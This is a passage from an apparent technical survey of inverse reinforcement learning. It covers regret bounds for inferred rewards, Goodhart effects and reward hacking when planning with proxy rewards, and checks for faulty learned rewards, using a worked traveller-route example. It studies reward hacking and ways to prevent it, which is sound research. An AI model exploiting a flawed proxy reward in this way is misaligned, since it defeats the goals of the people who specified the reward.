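The robot can resolve this ambiguity by considering what a person who anticipates its reaction would do. Someone who wants shape B would put the block on top, because that removes all doubt, so someone who puts it at the side must want shape A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, when every goal has an action that can identify it in this way, one round of this reasoning gives the best pair of policies for the whole game. Milli and Dragan's warning about people who aren't trying to teach applies here too. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that this way of interpreting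 actions at least gives the person more control over the robot, but people can use that control only if they know how the robot will interpret their actions.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for games in which a person and an assistant interact repeatedly and the person's preferences change. In each round the person sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. Their average reward per round is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. Halving this shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds if the two have not coordinated beforehand, and about four times as many if they have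 agreed on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can guarantee more than 63 per cent, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Their game is simpler than an MDP in that only what the players have learnt carries over from one round to the next. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm, which is demanding for someone who only wants help.

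## Testing a plan built on an inferred reward

After choosing a policy based on an inferred reward, a planner still has to determine how much value it could lose if that reward is wrong. The strongest guarantee requires the inferred reward R̂ to be within e of the true reward R for every state and action, in which case the regret is at most 2e/(1 − γ).

To prove this, note that an error of at most e per step adds up to at most e/(1 − γ) over a whole run. Replacing one reward with the other therefore changes the value of any policy by no more than that. If π is the best policy under R and π̂ is the best under R̂, then

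V(π, R) ≤ V(π, R̂) + e/(1 − γ)

≤ V(π̂, R̂) + e/(1 − γ)

≤ V(π̂, R) + 2e/(1 − γ).

The first and last lines swap the rewards, and the middle line holds because no policy beats π̂ under R̂.

With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound on regret is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, so an error of 0.1 per step may reduce the total reward by a fifth of the largest possible total.

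### Errors in states the data don't cover

A good fit to the data doesn't provide this guarantee, because e has to cover states that the demonstrator never entered. Suppose the record contains only long trips. A reward of −1 per step, 10 for arriving and 0 for the hazard then matches the true reward in every recorded state. If the true C is 350, the inferred reward is off by 350 at the hazard. At p = 0.1, the planner calculates that the short route is worth 7 and takes it. That route is actually worth −28, while the long one is worth 4, so the regret is 32.

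The traveller's choice of route rules out C = 0 only if the behaviour model is correct, including its assumption that the traveller knew about the short route.

Testing the reward on held-out trips doesn't help, because those are long trips too. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, make this objection to test sets in general, because planning with a reward takes the agent to states that the test data may not include. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, doubt that assuming a small uniform error is realistic, because in many of the practical cases they consider, the reward in use differs from the true one by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

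### What a finite record can guarantee

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how fast the error shrinks as the record grows. They assume that the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known temperature and discount factor. The demonstrator's behaviour then determines the reward except for one number per state. They set these numbers by choosing the compatible reward with the smallest average square over the demonstrator's own visits. Their method estimates the demonstrator's policy from the record and converts it into this reward.

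The guarantee also requires that the demonstrator's movements settle into a stable long-run pattern, that every candidate policy give every action at least some minimum probability, and that the set of candidates not be too rich. If that set contains the true policy, the average squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as much data.

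Continuous states need more data. If d measurements describe the state and β measures how smoothly the action values vary with them, the squared error falls as N^(−2β/(2β + d)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For β = 2, halving the typical error takes eight times as much data with two measurements and 128 times as much with ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent for a closely related problem, so another algorithm is unlikely to do much better.

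The result is still much weaker than a uniform bound because it weights each error by how often the demonstrator visits the state. If the demonstrator spends one step in 10,000 in some state, an error of 10 there adds only 0.01 to the average squared error. The typical error could then be 0.1 while the largest is 10, and with γ = 0.99 the uniform bound would allow a regret of 2,000. The estimate also converges to the canonical reward, which may not be the true one, so more data from the same environment doesn't solve the transfer problems described earlier.

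### When better planning makes things worse

If the inferred reward is only roughly right, planning with it may help at first and then do harm. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens in MDPs in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated grids, cliffs with a risk of falling, trees and random MDPs with up to 512 states. For each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten imperfect stand-ins, or *proxies*. They then planned with each proxy, starting from nearly random behaviour and moving in stages towards the proxy's best policy.

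In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true value rose and then fell. The proxies were mixtures of random rewards, so this figure doesn't estimate how often rewards inferred from behaviour fail in this way.

A planner that improves its policy step by step moves through the many-sided solid of possible occupancy measures in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises the true value if the proxy and true rewards point in directions less than 90 degrees apart. When the planner reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, which may lower the true value.

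Showing this with the two-route example requires a third option, so we use the scenic route again, which is worth −2. Suppose p is 0.1 and the true C is 50, but the planner has inferred that C is 0. If each route counts as a single action, the solid is a triangle with a route at each corner.

| Stage | Long | Short | Scenic | Value under the inferred reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
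| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.0 | 1.33 |
| The planner reaches the edge | 40% | 60% | 0 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Best policy under the inferred reward | 0 | 100% | 0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

At first the planner mostly gives up scenic trips, which are bad under both the inferred and the true reward. After that, it can raise the inferred reward only by replacing long trips with short ones, which lowers the true reward.

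Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when a planner should stop optimizing the inferred reward. The planner needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the inferred and true rewards, ignoring any part of them that no policy can affect. It stops when the inferred value gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the inferred reward, because going further would lower the value under some reward within that limit. In the example, the angle is about 38 degrees and the threshold is 4.0. The gain per unit of distance is 6.5 on the way to the edge and 2.1 along it, so the planner stops when it reaches the edge, where the true value is 2.8.

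The rule prevented a fall in every case tested, but it is pessimistic. If C were really 20, the short route would be worth 5 and the planner would lose 0.4 by stopping at the edge. In the experiments, stopping early reduced the reward by an average of 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may give no protection.

### Staying close to known behaviour

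Later work mostly limits how far the new policy may move from an existing one. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy and true rewards be positively correlated over the states and actions it visits. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving. But Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that cars maximising average speed might block the slip roads onto a motorway.

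Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty based on the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures,

χ² = Σ d(s, a)² / d_base(s, a) − 1,

and prove that this gives a lower limit on the improvement in true value. In the two-route example, a planner that switches entirely to a route the base policy takes on 1 per cent of trips has a divergence of 99. If the base policy never takes that route, the divergence is infinite and the planner can't use it at all. The method worked better than penalising differences in action probabilities in tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and language models.

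Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead plan for the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case returns than the policies of Laidlaw and colleagues. The correlation doesn't limit rewards in states that the base policy never visits, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. Their guarantee therefore covers only policies that stay out of those states. Both methods protect the traveller from an unknown hazard by avoiding unfamiliar roads, but they would also keep the traveller off the short route after its repair.

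Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a very capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe because extreme outcomes take skill to bring about. The capable agent does far worse than random behaviour unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids disaster and still produces valuable outcomes. They assume that the proxy gives no information about the environment beyond what the true reward gives. A proxy inferred from demonstrations may break this assumption, since people adapt their behaviour to their environment.

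Some reward errors are harmless, and some can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy's probabilities in small steps. Errors hardly matter for options that start with a very low probability. Underrating a mediocre option can speed up learning, because the training might otherwise stay stuck on that option for a long time. An exact planner doesn't get stuck, so it wouldn't benefit in this way.

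### Planning over a shorter horizon

The planner also has to choose a discount factor. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that when demonstrations are scarce, a planner often matches the demonstrator better if it looks less far ahead than the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator's discount factor is γ₀ and the planner uses a smaller γ, they extend the uniform bound to

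2e/(1 − γ) + (γ₀ − γ)Rmax / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)).

The second term is the loss from short-sighted planning. The first grows with γ, partly because small errors add up over more steps and partly because, they argue, a larger γ allows more policies to be optimal for some reward, which makes overfitting easier.

The bound is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. With γ₀ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, lowering γ to 0.98 already adds 50, half of the largest possible value. The argument about the number of policies also seems to assume that the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed. If that action can vary, every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward even at γ = 0.

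Xu and colleagues' experiments are more convincing. They adapted Ng and Russell's linear programme and maximum-entropy IRL, and counted the states in which the resulting policy differed from the demonstrator's. On four kinds of grid task, the best discount factor for both methods was below the true value of 0.99. They also found a good discount factor without knowing the true one, by fitting rewards to 80 per cent of the data with each of 20 discount factors and keeping the factor that best predicted the rest.

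This need not contradict the finding that IRL doesn't tolerate a wrong discount factor, because the tests measure different things. Xu and colleagues measure agreement with the demonstrator in the original environment, where errors in the reward and the discount factor can cancel. If a planner assumes γ = 0.9 when it infers the reward from a long trip by a traveller who doesn't discount, it infers that C is at least 55 instead of at least 30. If it also plans with γ = 0.9, it still picks the right route on that road, but it may pick the wrong one on another road.

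### Rewards that fail a new agent

Many methods train a policy while fitting the reward, and researchers often judge the reward by how well that policy does. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, instead froze the finished reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. They inferred rewards from simulated preferences between pairs of paths, not from demonstrations, but the test applies equally to IRL.

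In one task, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah learns to run. When the original agent trained more between rounds of questions, it performed better but the new agents performed worse. With the most training, nearly all the recorded paths came from good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect this made the reward a poor guide for a beginner that can't yet run.

In another task, an agent earns rewards for staying in one of two rooms. The original agent seldom left that room, so there was little data about the other, and the neural network sometimes mistakenly assigned high rewards there. Some new agents pursued those rewards and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks reduced the false rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original one.

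A wrong reward can also pass such a test by luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a grid with a goal in one of two corners, where the fitted reward differed greatly from the true one. The paper reports that adding a second goal distorted the fitted values, yet the agent still behaved well. The same reward would have attracted the agent to an object that destroys goals.

### Planning afresh and changing the environment

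A sensible first check is to discard any policy left over from the fit, plan again from the inferred reward alone, and compare the result with the demonstrator's behaviour. With C = 0, the new plan takes the short route, which the traveller never took, so the error is obvious. The check misses any error that leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, at p = 0.1, C = 31 and C = 500 both pass.

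Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this comparison to repair rewards. They plan with the current reward, ask a person to choose between the resulting paths and those of a reference policy, and add a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. This method outperformed learning a reward from scratch on a set of standard problems and needed far fewer human answers.

However, comparing single trips can hide errors about risk. A safe short trip is worth 8, a long one 4 and an accident −2 − C, so the order is the same whether C is 0 or 350. A person who ranks trips correctly will therefore always give the same ranking as the faulty reward. To reveal the error, the person has to be asked to compare the routes with their risks rather than completed trips.

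The second check is to change the transition probabilities and plan again. This exposes the redistributed reward described earlier, which sends the agent down the short route when p rises to 0.2. Detecting less obvious errors requires fresh demonstrations or a person who can judge the new plans. At p = 0.02, for instance, a C of 31 and a C of 500 lead to different routes, but the plans alone don't show which is right. Testing on simulated roads without the hazard would not reveal the error in C.

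### Comparing how rewards rank policies

The third check compares whole reward functions. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers but no decisions, while a tiny reward and its exact opposite are numerically close. The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues avoid this in three steps. They remove the differences due to potential shaping and redistribution, rescale both rewards to the same size, and then measure how far apart they are. One way to do the first step is to pick any policy π, calculate its values under R, and replace each reward with the average over next states of

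R(s, a, s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′).

The distance gives both a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case regret, measured as a share of the range of possible values. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures.

Skalse and Abate's earlier results on wrong behaviour models use a distance of this kind. On their scale from 0 to 1, almost all pairs of unrelated rewards have a distance close to 0.5, so a distance of 0.4 is poor. Distances estimated from samples can also be too high. In a simulated robot arm, a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, on a scale up to 2. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly.

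The true reward is unknown outside a benchmark, so a planner can only compare inferred rewards with one another, for example those inferred from two halves of the record. If both halves share a mistake, the distance between the rewards will be small even if both are wrong. Two rewards can also be far apart and still give the same best route. With the three routes at p = 0.1, the angle between the rewards for C = 50 and C = 0 is 38 degrees, and for C = 50 and C = 350 it is 91 degrees. But if C is really 50, planning with 350 gives the right route and planning with 0 gives the wrong one. The larger angle arises because C = 50 and C = 350 rank the short and scenic routes differently, which doesn't affect the best choice. The distance also depends on the transition probabilities, so the planner should use those of the environment where the agent will act.

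### Inspecting states the data never visit

The fourth check is to list the states that the new policy visits often but the demonstrator rarely or never visited, and have a person check their inferred rewards. An error in a state's reward affects a policy's value in proportion to how often the policy visits that state, so errors in these states are the most likely to be both large and damaging. When the inferred C is 0, the list contains the middle of the short route and the hazard, and the person can see that the hazard has no inferred penalty.

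On a large map the list may be too long to read. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, Liu and colleagues' method can calculate the weights that would hurt the chosen policy most, and a person can check whether those weights are plausible.

This check misses places that the new policy avoids. If the inferred reward is wrongly very low along a fourth route, the planner never takes that route and nobody inspects it, even if it is the best of the four. A person will also not notice a hazard that the map shows as an ordinary square.

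### Varying the behaviour model

The last check is to infer the reward again under different assumptions about the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate mention several that psychological research supports, such as risk aversion and discounting that is steep at first and then levels off. The planner can also vary the assumption about which options the demonstrator considered.

Suppose a traveller takes the long route on nine trips out of ten at p = 0.1. The inferred penalty C is about 41 if the temperature is 0.5, 52 if it is 1, and 74 if it is 2. On a road with p = 0.08, the break-even penalty is 40, so all three estimates favour the long route. At p = 0.06, the break-even penalty is about 57, and only the highest estimate favours the long route, so the planner should find out more about the traveller before using that road.

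Agreement between the models is reassuring only if they differ in the assumption that is wrong. All three estimates assume the traveller knows p, so they will all be too high if the traveller believes p is 0.3, as in the earlier example.
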